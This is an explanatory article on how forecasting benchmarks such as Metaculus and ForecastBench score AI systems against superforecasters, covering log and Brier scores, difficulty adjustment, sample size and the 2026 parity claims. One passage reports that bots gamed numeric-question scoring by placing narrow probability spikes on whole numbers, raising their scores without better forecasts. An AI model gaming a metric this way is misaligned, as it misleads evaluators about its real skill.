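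Metaculus measured calibration and discrimination separately in its first AI tournament, in the third quarter of 2024. The bot team expected too many things to happen. Events it put at around 29% happened only 12% of the time. To measure discrimination, Metaculus compared the average forecast for events that happened with the average for events that didn't. The difference was 36 percentage points for the Pros and 21 for the bots, and Metaculus took the bots' smaller difference as a sign that they knew less.

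They probably did, but forecasts further from 50% also widen the gap. B would have a gap of 36 points and C a gap of 59, although both sort the questions identically. The 2024 bots stayed closer to 50% than the Pros did, which may explain part of their smaller gap.

### Peer and head-to-head scores

Metaculus builds its comparisons on the log score. A peer score is 100 times the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question. If *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and *G* is the geometric mean of the probabilities the others gave it, this works out as

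peer score = 100 × ln(*p*/*G*).

Suppose three people give probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60% to an event that happens. Their peer scores are about +26.2, +8.5 and −34.7. Peer scores on a question always add up to zero, so a forecaster's score depends on how well the others do. The median forecast of Metaculus's users has an average peer score of 14.8 against those users, but Metaculus warns that the same score against bots means something different.

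One confident error can lower a forecaster's score a lot. During the 2024 tournament, a bot that Metaculus ran on Claude gave the song "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, while the median bot gave it 62%. The song won, and the bot got a peer score of −383, meaning the other bots had given the outcome about 46 times as much probability. In late September the bot ranked 40th among the bots but first in the comparison with the Pros, who hadn't answered that question. Metaculus attributed such differences in ranking mostly to noise.

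A head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants, so *G* is just the other side's probability. If the bots give 80% and the Pros 90% to an event that happens, the bots score

100 × ln(0.8/0.9) ≈ −11.8.

If the event doesn't happen, the score uses the probabilities given to No, which were 20% for the bots and 10% for the Pros. The bots then score 100 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about +69.3. Their expected score is zero when the event's true probability is about 85%. Above that, the Pros' 90% is the better forecast, even though it does much worse than the bots' forecast when the event doesn't happen.

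Dividing an average score by 100 and taking the exponential converts it back into a ratio. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, and *e*^(−0.2003) is about 0.82, so in a typical (geometric mean) comparison the bots gave the actual outcome 82% as much probability as the Pros did. The average of −0.26 that Wilson reports for summer 2026 corresponds to 99.7%. If the Pros had given the actual outcome 90%, the equivalent bot forecasts would be 74% for the 2025 average and 89.8% for the 2026 average.

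These ratios are approximate because the tournaments also include numeric questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. For these, the forecaster submits a probability curve over a range of values, and the score uses the height of the curve at the actual value in place of *p*. The score doesn't reward closeness itself, so a narrow curve that peaks slightly to one side of the answer can score as badly as one that peaks far away. Metaculus considered scores that reward closeness, but its users expressed no strong preference in a survey, and it kept the existing method.

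To avoid extreme scores, Metaculus adds 0.01 to the height of a forecast's probability curve everywhere and limits its peaks to about 35, on a scale where a flat curve has height 1. If the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus treats the question as a yes-or-no question about whether it would.

Metaculus also appears to halve scores on numeric questions. It lists a maximum peer score of 691 for yes-or-no questions, which is 100 × ln(0.999/0.001), and 408 for numeric ones. The same formula with curve heights of 35 and 0.01 gives 816, exactly twice the listed numeric limit. If numeric scores are halved, a score of −20 means that the bots' curve was about two thirds as high as the Pros' at the answer.

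Bots have exploited these curves on questions whose answers must be whole numbers. A bot can concentrate its probability in narrow spikes at the whole numbers, which raises its score without improving the forecast. People can't easily do this because they have to draw their curves on a screen. Metaculus responds by converting such questions to a format that scores the probability of each possible value. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst forecasts.

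### The Brier Index and its correction

Since March 2026 ForecastBench has mainly reported a rescaled Brier score, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds converted Brier scores into an index because few people have any feeling for squared probabilities. Always saying 50% scores 50 on the index, and perfect foresight scores 100. When they wrote, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converted to 70.6, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converted to 67.9. A forecaster would also score 70.6 by giving 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't. A forecaster who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't scores only 51, despite being on the right side every time, so the index should not be read as the percentage of questions someone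 gets right.

The original post called the index strictly proper, on the grounds that it always moves in the opposite direction to the Brier score. A reader pointed out that this isn't enough, and the institute corrected the claim in an addendum on 5 March. With a single question, the square root undoes the square, and the index becomes 100 × (1 − |*f* − *o*|), which depends on the absolute error. The expected absolute error is

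*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *p* + *f*(1 − 2*p*).

This is a straight line in *f*, so the best answer is 100% if *p* is above one half and 0% if it is below. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance would expect an index of 58 from forecasting 70%, but 70 from forecasting 100%.

The incentive to exaggerate shrinks quickly as questions are added, because the average Brier score becomes more predictable and taking its square root then has little effect on which forecast is best. In the institute's example of ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast is already very close to 70%. ForecastBench has hundreds of questions, though many are related. Metaculus relies on a similar argument for its prizes, which are proportional to the square of a forecaster's total peer score.

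Converting Brier scores to the index doesn't change ForecastBench's ranking. The institute averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so a lower average Brier score always means a higher index. If it converted each question's score before averaging, the order could change. The three imaginary forecasters would then get 50 (A), 68 (B) and 79 (C), which would put the overconfident C first.

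The new index changed the estimate of when AI would catch up with the superforecasters. Kučinskas and colleagues had made this estimate by drawing a straight line through the best AI scores over time. The line reached parity in March 2027 with Brier scores and in May 2027 with the index. The dates differ because steady progress in Brier score speeds up on the index, where an improvement from 0.20 to 0.19 adds 1.1 points and one from 0.10 to 0.09 adds 1.6. The Forecasting Research Institute had no strong evidence for preferring either line. Both dates were later than July 2026, when the institute reported likely parity, but that month was within the 95% interval of each estimate.

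Comparing index values from different dates also requires care. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts from July 2024 had not become less accurate relative to the market. The published figure includes a constant for the average difficulty of the questions, which had risen by more than a third. The constant also affects percentage comparisons. In April Good Judgment converted the superforecasters' 80.3 and the best AI system's 75.8 back into Brier scores of roughly 0.039 and 0.059, and concluded that the AI's error was about 50% larger. With August's constant, the same gap of 0.02 would have made the AI's error about 33% larger.

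## Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Suppose forecaster D always gives the right probability and forecaster E always gives one that is 10 percentage points too high. Each answers a hundred questions, some easy and some hard. On the easy ones, 10% of the events happen, so D says 10% and E says 20%. On the hard ones, 40% happen, so D says 40% and E says 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score on easy questions | Brier score on hard questions | Questions answered | Average Brier score |
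|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.09 | 0.24 | 20 easy, 80 hard | 0.21 |
| E | 0.10 | 0.25 | 80 easy, 20 hard | 0.13 |

D is more accurate on both kinds of question, but E has a much better average. This can happen because one part of the expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the question. E's errors add 0.01 per question, while moving from an easy question to a hard one adds 0.15. Aldous, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) that *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for everyone who answers the same questions, so it cancels out when their scores are compared.

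Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017) argue in *An IRT forecasting model* that forecasters who can choose their questions pick subjects they know or events that look predictable, so their raw scores overstate their skill. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project chose their questions freely and answered about 55 a year on average, leaving about two thirds of the possible forecaster-question pairs without a forecast.

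Scoring forecasters before all the questions have resolved causes another kind of selection. Metaculus gives the example of a ten-year tournament with 100 questions about whether something will happen before 2034, each with a 20% chance of Yes. After a year, about two have resolved, both as Yes, because a question can't resolve No until the deadline. Someone who said 50% throughout then has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who correctly said 20% has a worse score of 0.64. After ten years, the correct forecaster has the better score, 0.16 against 0.25. Metaculus therefore left questions that resolved early out of its analysis until their scheduled dates. ForecastBench's human comparison may have some of this bias, since only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026.

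### Common questions and relative scores

*ForecastBench* began with the simplest remedy, which was to compare forecasters on a common set of questions. In 2024 its human forecasters answered 200 of the questions that the AI systems received, and every system had to answer all of its questions. If a system skipped one, *ForecastBench* used the crowd's forecast for a market question and 50% for a dataset question. The crowd's forecast is a generous substitute, but the designers didn't want systems to gain an advantage just by scraping it from the market websites.

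Metaculus's head-to-head score also uses only questions that both sides answered, so a bot that joins a tournament late isn't penalised for the questions it missed. But the set of shared questions shrinks as more forecasters join, and sometimes none remain. Bo and colleagues give the example of two financial analysts who forecast earnings, one for carmakers and the other for telecommunications companies. A difference in their scores may only show that one industry is more predictable. Forecasters tested at different times can also have no questions in common. On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, shares no questions with the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024.

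Another remedy is to score people relative to everyone else who answered the same question. A z-score, the simplest of the adjustments that *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) lists, subtracts the group's average score on the question and divides by the spread of scores. Peer scores work similarly. Both are fair only if the groups answering different questions are similarly skilled. If experts mostly answer the hard questions and beginners the easy ones, an average forecaster will look bad on the hard questions and good on the easy ones.

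*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* considers a remedy that needs no opponents at all. Someone who says *f* implicitly expects a Brier score of *f*(1 − *f*), so one could compare the score a forecaster got with the score the forecaster expected. This takes difficulty into account, but it isn't proper. If the true probability is *p*, the actual score minus the self-expected one averages

(2*f* − 1)(*f* − *p*),

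which is lowest when *f* is halfway between *p* and 50%. A forecaster who believes 90% would therefore do best to say 70%, and then appear to beat expectations by 0.08.

### Item response models

School tests have the same problem when pupils sit different papers, and psychologists deal with it by estimating pupils' ability and the questions' properties together. In a common version of these item response models, a person of ability *θ* answers a question correctly with probability

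1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates. Someone whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 91% of the time if *a* is 2.3, but only 57% of the time if *a* is 0.3. A question of the second kind reveals little about anyone's ability.

Bo and colleagues adapted the model to Brier scores. They rounded each forecast to one of six values between 0 and 100%, which discards some information. They then fitted the model to forecasts on 157 questions from 241 of the Good Judgment Project's most active forecasters. The skill estimate is in effect a weighted Brier score that gives more weight to questions that better separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

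A simulation with 300 forecasters tested how well the method handles missing answers. The correlation between estimated and true skill was 0.97 with complete data, 0.88 after 80% of the answers were deleted at random, and 0.85 when the deletions depended on skill. These results are good, but they show only that the estimation works if the model is right, because the simulated forecasts came from the model itself.

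On real data the gain was smaller. The skill estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variation in 130 forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year, while their earlier Brier scores explained 37%. Using the model to compare people with no questions in common also requires assuming that they come from the same population and that a single kind of skill matters for all the questions. Both assumptions may fail when comparing an expert on carmakers with an expert on telecommunications.

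The model fitted 22 of the 157 questions poorly, including 13 of the 32 on which the status quo changed but only 7 of the 120 on which it held. The 22 questions barely separated strong forecasters from weak ones, so the model gave them little weight. That makes sense if the changes were unpredictable, and it makes the ranking more stable. But it also means that the ranking mostly measures skill on questions where the status quo held, which is a problem for anyone interested in rare events.

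ProphetArena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* describes a benchmark that uses psychometric measures alongside the Brier score. ForecastBench uses a simpler model without separate weights for each question.

### ForecastBench's adjustment

For dataset questions, ForecastBench assumes that the squared error of forecaster *f* on question *i* is a sum:

score = *μ* + *α*_f + *γ*_i + *ε*.

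Here *μ* is an overall average, *α*_f is the forecaster effect, *γ*_i is the question effect (its difficulty) and *ε* is whatever is left over. Fitting the model to everyone's scores at once gives an estimate of each forecaster's accuracy on questions of average difficulty. Two forecasters don't need any questions in common, as long as others connect them. In this invented example, model X provides the connection:

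| Forecaster | Brier score in round 1 | Brier score in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | no forecasts |
| Model X | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Model Y | no forecasts | 0.15 |

Model X did 0.04 worse in round 2, so the calculation treats that round as 0.04 harder. Y's score of 0.15 in round 2 then corresponds to 0.11 in round 1, slightly behind the superforecasters.

But X may have done worse partly because its knowledge was out of date. If that explains half of the drop, round 2 was only 0.02 harder, and Y's score corresponds to 0.13. Using an ageing model to estimate difficulty therefore makes newer models look better than they are. ForecastBench limits this by excluding models from its difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. Each extra link between two forecasters still adds error, and the Forecasting Research Institute says its comparison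 with the 2024 superforecasters becomes less reliable over time.

Forecasters who answered different market questions can be compared through the market price, since every such question has one. On the tournament leaderboard, which is open to systems with any tools, a question's difficulty is the squared error of its market price on the day forecasts are due. A forecaster's adjusted score is its squared error minus the market's, averaged over the questions it answered, so a negative score means it did better than the market. Dominus, who reconstructed the calculation from ForecastBench's code, reports that the institute chose the market price as the reference because systems with tools can look it up themselves.

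This adjustment uses market prices as the baseline for every question and assumes that their accuracy stays constant. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, a 2026 system is measured against a stronger baseline than the superforecasters were, and the adjustment understates its skill. If prices have become less accurate, the adjustment overstates it.

On the 57 resolved market questions the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. To turn this back into something that resembles an ordinary Brier score, ForecastBench adds the market's average squared error over the whole pool of resolved market questions. In August 2026 that was 0.076935, so the result was

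−0.0173 + 0.076935 ≈ 0.0596,

and the Brier Index was (1 − √0.0596) × 100, or 75.6.

A rise in this constant accounts for the whole 4.7-point drop in the published index between April and August:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average squared error over the pool | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

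Everyone's index moves when the pool average does, so the drift changes the apparent size of gaps but not the order on any given day. The superforecasters' lead over the market shrank from 3.99 index points to 3.34, although the underlying gap stayed at 0.0173. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score, which doesn't have this problem.

Subtracting the market's error doesn't change anyone's rank when all forecasters answered the same questions, because it takes the same amount from each of them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data. The subtraction can change the ranking only when forecasters answered different questions, which is the case it was designed for.

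### Does a forecaster's edge depend on difficulty?

The institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. According to Dominus, its technical report on the updated ranking method gives these rank correlations with true skill, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering:

| Method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score | 0.81 |
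| Brier score minus a reference forecast's | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

That is a large improvement over the raw score, but a simulation can only show how well a method works under the simulated conditions. Both versions of the adjustment assume that a forecaster's advantage is the same on easy and hard questions. If some forecasters are especially good on hard questions, even their adjusted scores will overstate their overall skill when they answer many hard questions.

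Dominus tested the assumption on 423,396 resolved market forecasts and found that it doesn't hold. When the market's squared error was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so forecasters did better relative to the market on questions the market got badly wrong.

A forecaster with no insight can produce this result. Suppose the price of a contract is 10% and a timid forecaster says 20%. If the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.81 and the forecaster's is 0.64. If it doesn't, they are 0.01 and 0.04. The market's error differs by 0.80 between the two cases and the forecaster's by 0.60, so the forecaster seems to make up a quarter of the difference merely by staying closer to 50%.

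A second test avoids the problem by grouping questions by market price, which everyone could see beforehand, instead of by how wrong that price was. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was near 50% and worst where it was near 0 or 100%. The gap between these groups was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' margin over the market.

Stronger forecasters varied less, with a spread of 0.013 among the 90 entries that were not demonstrably worse than the market. Dominus used these entries to recalculate the superforecasters' score as if their questions had had the same mix of prices as the full pool, and the score moved only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. The assumption is therefore wrong in general, but the error seems too small to matter for this comparison. The check covers only differences in price, and the questions of 2024 and 2026 may differ in other ways.

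### How many questions a small gap needs

A fair comparison can still be too noisy to settle anything. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation *σ* across questions, and the true average gap is Δ, then an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level requires about

7.84 × *σ*²/Δ²

independent questions. If the standard deviation is 0.15, halving the gap from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the number of questions from about 440 to about 1,760.

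Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random errors. A forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question contests. Another, with twice as much noise, won 8% of the time. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill reached statistical significance in fewer than half the simulations.

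Both sides in those contests answered the same questions, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Suppose the true probabilities for a set of questions are spread evenly from 5% to 95%, and one forecaster knows them while another is off by 5 points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Their expected Brier scores differ by 0.0025. By the formula above, detecting that difference takes about 2,100 questions if both forecasters answer the same ones. If they answer separate sets and nobody adjusts the scores, it takes nearly 100,000 questions each, because most of the variation in a Brier score comes from how the events turn out. Subtracting the market's squared error on each question recovers much of the lost precision, because that error depends on the same outcomes.

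The 95% interval for the superforecasters' margin over the market runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. With that much variation, reliably detecting a true margin of 0.0173 would take about 110 questions, roughly twice as many as have resolved.

The gap in Metaculus's latest comparison was too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson reports that the Pro Forecasters led by 0.26 points in summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The implied margin of error is about 6 points either way. If the true gap were 0.26 points, a tournament would need over a thousand times as many questions to detect it reliably.

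### Questions that share an outcome

These calculations assume that questions are independent, but many are linked, like those about Gaza in the set that Bosse and colleagues generated. In 2024 Metaculus asked which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox before the end of the year. Those 15 questions provide more information than one independent question would, but much less than 15 would.

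Metaculus deals with this by giving related questions less weight. A question asked for the second time counts half, and one asked for the third time a third. In a group of *N* logically linked questions, such as whether a figure will exceed 0, 1 or 2, each gets a weight of

log₂(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

Three such questions count as 1.5 in total, and 64 questions on which team will win a tournament count as about six. Metaculus acknowledges that the formula is a judgment call, but it is usually better than treating every question as independent.

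Weighting changed the bots' rankings considerably in the 2024 tournament. One bot rose from 13th place to 6th, largely because three bad forecasts about geomagnetic storms counted as only 1.5 forecasts. Another fell from 18th to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Weighting also widens the margins of error, because it reduces the effective number of questions. The bot that led the comparison with the Pros in late September had a 95% interval from −14 to +28.

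ForecastBench has a similar problem with its dates. Dominus reports 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters. But the human set had 200 questions, 90 of them market questions, so the 521 appear to be about 110 questions counted at up to five dates each. The outcomes at those dates are related, since a country that has more riots than usual over the next 90 days is more likely to have more than usual over the next 180. If a question's scores at different dates have a correlation of 0.5, the 521 forecasts contain about as much information as 170 independent ones.

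### The best of several hundred entrants

With many entrants, the top score is partly due to luck. Metaculus compares the problem to tossing 100 fair coins five times each. About three will come up heads every time, and it would be a mistake to conclude that those three are biased.

In Aldous's simulations of forecasting contests with 100 questions, the winner of a large tournament is not necessarily likely to be among the most accurate forecasters. His questions have true probabilities from 5% to 95%. If 100 contestants are each off by 5 points in random directions, about 27 of them should beat a contestant who knows every true probability. Each is unlikely to do so, but there are so many of them that the winner is whoever had the most luck.

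The same effect exaggerates the winner's score. If 100 equally good entrants each have an independent standard error of 0.005, the best of them will on average appear about 0.0125 better than it is. The effect is smaller when entrants answer the same questions, because their errors are partly correlated, but a developer who submits several versions of a system has more chances to rank first by luck.

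Such leaders tend to fall in the ranking as new results come in. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, and that three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved. The ranking as a whole is steadier than its top places. When Vaticinus Research split each round's questions into random halves, the rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of 0.87. Most entries are easy to tell apart because they range from very weak to very strong. But according to Dominus, the institute found that only about 70% of the systems in the top quarter on market questions stay there after 50 days.

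Metaculus avoids the problem by planning a single comparison. It picks a team of the best bots using only questions that the Pros didn't answer, then compares the team's median with the Pros' median on the questions both answered. Because the two sets of questions are separate, a bot's luck on the first shouldn't carry over to the second.

Dominus instead tested all 527 ForecastBench entries with enough data against the market price, and applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Before the correction, 437 entries were significantly worse than the market. If the other 90 were all equal to it, about two would look significantly better by chance. Two did, the superforecasters' median and one of Cassi's systems, but neither was significantly better after the correction.

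Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi still deserve an uncorrected test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its human standard before they had made any forecasts. It is less convincing for Cassi, whose system the institute singled out in July because it topped the leaderboard. Most of the results that put it there were also in the data that Dominus tested in August.

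## AI systems against superforecasters on ForecastBench

Every comparison between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench uses human forecasts from July 2024. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round of superforecasts for that autumn, but no results had appeared by early December.

### The human forecasts

*ForecastBench* recruited 39 superforecasters for a nine-day study. Each first worked alone on 20 random questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, they entered a group stage, where they could read one another's forecasts and reasoning, discuss the questions, change their answers and take on more questions. They received $1,000 each, plus bonuses for individual accuracy. Every question got at least three forecasts, with an average of eight. The superforecaster entry on the leaderboard uses the median forecast for each question.

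The researchers also recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for paid survey participants. They paid each person $10 to answer 20 random questions from the same set in a one-hour survey, or about three minutes per question. Questions got 49 responses on average. Both groups saw the current market price with each market question.

The first results came out in 2024. These are Brier scores on the 200 questions, for forecasts up to 180 days ahead:

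| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public's median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without market prices | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The best AI entry was Claude 3.5 Sonnet when given market prices. It was more accurate than the superforecasters on only 31% of the questions, and their overall lead was statistically significant (p < 0.001). It tied with the public overall because its better results on dataset questions offset its worse results on market questions.

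The overall score is the simple average of the dataset and market scores, so 76 market questions counted as much as 422 forecasts on dataset questions. Some market questions were still open, so the researchers scored them against the latest market price instead of an outcome.

The gap was wider on questions about pairs of events, even though the researchers put the superforecasters at a disadvantage by multiplying their probabilities for each event as if the events were independent. With these questions included, the superforecasters scored 0.076 and the best model, GPT-4o, scored 0.130.

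### The gap closes

By October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute had begun adjusting scores for question difficulty. On this scale, where lower is better, the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best AI system, scored 0.101, partly by staying very close to the market prices it was shown. The public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. The institute pointed out that the remaining gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was smaller than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which had taken nearly two years. It expected better-equipped systems to do better, because its own test runs gave the models only basic prompts and no news.

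The institute opened the leaderboard to outside teams that month. By January an early version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and a system from Cassi were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. Bastani and colleagues report 0.102 for Grok, no improvement on GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October. The gap had still narrowed slightly, because the superforecasters' score had risen to about 0.085. They had made no new forecasts, but adjusted scores can shift as more questions resolve, so a change of a few thousandths between two dates is weak evidence of progress. In March the gap was still 0.017.

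Some reports that spring already put AI ahead of the superforecasters because they used ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard rather than its tournament leaderboard. A new system appears on the preliminary board once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days, and on the tournament board after 50 days. Only the tournament board has market and overall scores. Four Google DeepMind models outranked the superforecasters on the preliminary board in March, three of them only briefly. On the tournament board in April, the superforecasters led on dataset questions, on market questions and overall.

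Superforecasters lost their lead in stages. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May. On market questions, Dominus says an AI system first moved ahead on 29 June, and that system was Cassi's. The system's name includes the date 10 May 2026, exactly 50 days earlier, so it probably took the lead on the day it became eligible for the leaderboard. If so, the change came from one new entry rather than gradual improvement across the field. Cassi told the institute that it had kept the overall design from January and made incremental changes to how the system gathers and combines information.

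On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. It tested each of the top systems against the assumption that the system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters overall:

| System | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

Cassi's result is compatible with either parity or a moderate difference. The institute wrote that the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

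On market questions in August, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's and Cassi's was 0.0220 better, so Cassi led by 0.0047, or one point on the Brier Index (76.6 against 75.6). Dominus gives a 95% interval for each margin over the market. If the two errors are independent, which is reasonable because the two sides answered different questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.024. The true gap could therefore be anything from a Cassi lead of almost 0.03 to a superforecaster lead of about 0.02.

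AI systems look stronger on dataset questions. By mid-July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, where until recently only one had. The top three came from Torchcast, a team that combines models it trained itself with commercial ones. The institute expected many of the 17 to keep their lead on dataset questions once they reached the tournament board.

In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the institute, said AI forecasters matched or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. It put general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

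### How well did the institute predict this?

The institute has tried to forecast the date of parity since the beginning. In 2024 it estimated that a model would match the superforecasters when its training took about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That was hardly a forecast at all, because the top of the 95% interval was nearly 900 times the bottom. From October 2025 it instead drew a straight line through the best AI scores over time:

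| Projection made | Parity overall | Parity on dataset questions | Parity on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | November 2026 | June 2026 | March 2026 |
| January 2026 | November 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| March 2026 | March 2027 with Brier scores, May 2027 with the Brier Index | none | none |
| What happened | likely parity reported in July 2026 | May 2026 | AI ahead from 29 June 2026 |

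The dataset projections were off by only a month. The first two overall projections were each about four months too late, and the March projections, made with the most data, were the furthest off. The best AI score had hardly changed since October, which flattened the trend line just before stronger systems arrived. In January the institute described the gap as about one year of progress, but it closed in roughly half that time.

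None of these misses is serious, because the intervals were wide. The October projection's interval for overall parity ran from December 2025 to January 2028. The comparison also makes the projections look slightly worse than they were, because they estimated when the best AI score would equal the superforecasters' score, while the July announcement required only that the two scores be too close to tell apart, which can happen earlier.

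The October projection had overall parity arriving months after parity on dataset questions and market questions separately, probably because different models led on each. OpenAI's o3 was the best on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions, but overall parity requires a single system that is good at both.

Other people mostly expected slower progress than occurred. In a podcast shortly before the October update, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two. In February 2026 the institute published a survey asking when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Beating the score is harder than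 matching it, so 2028 could still be about right.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has been the most persistent critic of the parity claim. The institute behind ForecastBench would be an unlikely opponent of superforecasters, since Philip Tetlock, who co-led the project that first identified them, helped design the benchmark. The institute's own caveats cover much of what Good Judgment objects to.

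Eight days after the July announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argued that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made at a single point in 2024. The institute had listed the age of the human forecasts first among its caveats, and had acknowledged in October that superforecasters might improve, including by using LLMs. The data still suggest that the best AI systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters were in July 2024, but superforecasters using 2026 tools might well be better than that. Good Judgment says that LLMs have not matched superforecasters in its own client work, though it admits the sample is small.

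The second complaint is that the AI systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. The institute doesn't dispute this. It relies on its adjustment for question difficulty, which did well in simulations but which the institute says becomes less reliable over time.

AI systems can also be tested on old questions that superforecasters have already answered. In one such test on ForecastBench questions, listed in *AI forecasting in 2026*, the AI scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. But the outcomes were already known when the AI answered, so they could have leaked to it. The analysis does not treat such results as proof that any bot equals a superforecaster, and recommends live tests instead.

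Good Judgment also objects that AI developers can prepare for the dataset questions because the templates are public. The institute accepts that LLMs may have an advantage on these questions, which it planned to update in autumn 2026. The templates don't reveal any outcomes, so a developer who builds a good tool for predicting riot counts does predict them better, but this skill may not help with anything else. Good Judgment notes that nobody would hire a team of superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a particular city.

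This objection doesn't apply directly to market questions, which have no template and on which Cassi took the lead. But some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can also be answered largely from data. Good Judgment also suspects that top systems rely on market prices, in which case some of their accuracy would come from the market.

The fourth objection is about working conditions. Good Judgment says the superforecasters had too many questions and too little time, and worked largely alone with minimal updating, although earlier research had found that teams outperform individuals. The institute's July announcement didn't address this, but the study's design partly does. The superforecasters spent the second half of the nine days discussing and revising their forecasts as a group, so the forecasts weren't purely individual. The AI systems couldn't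 revise their forecasts after the deadline either, so neither side could use later news.

The point about workload is stronger. Eight forecasts on each of 200 questions make 1,600 forecasts, so each superforecaster answered about 41 questions on average. Most dataset questions asked for probabilities for eight dates, which meant roughly 200 probabilities per person in nine days. However, only 20 questions per person were compulsory, and the superforecasters chose to do the rest.

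A typical Good Judgment project has at least 16 superforecasters per question, as well as colleagues who challenge the group's reasoning. Having 16 forecasters instead of eight would probably make little difference by itself. If their errors have a correlation of one half, doubling the group reduces the error variance of their average forecast by less than 6%. Longer discussion and organised criticism could help more, but nobody has measured their effect on these questions.

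The last objection is that AI gets many attempts. New systems enter every two weeks, and one superforecaster in the institute's survey warned that sooner or later a system would beat the human score by chance. Good Judgment points out that the institute's report on the survey included this concern but the blog post summarising it did not. The 50-day wait is the main safeguard on the tournament board. The institute considers early results on the preliminary board fairly stable, but the three DeepMind models that soon lost their places are a reason for caution.

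Luck could easily explain why Cassi ranks above the superforecasters on market questions, since its lead is only about a fifth of the margin of error. Luck is a weaker explanation for the broader finding that AI systems and superforecasters perform about equally well, because systems from three different companies came close to the superforecasters overall. But these systems answered many of the same questions, so the same lucky outcomes could have helped all of them.

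### What a new round could settle

New human forecasts would address several of these objections. They would replace the 2024 forecasts, and if the AI systems answered the same questions, the comparison would no longer depend on extrapolation. New dataset questions would also give developers less time to prepare. But Good Judgment expects another round like the last one to "merely reset the clock". It would prefer a continuing public contest in which forecasters update their answers, questions come in several formats, and decision-makers choose the topics.

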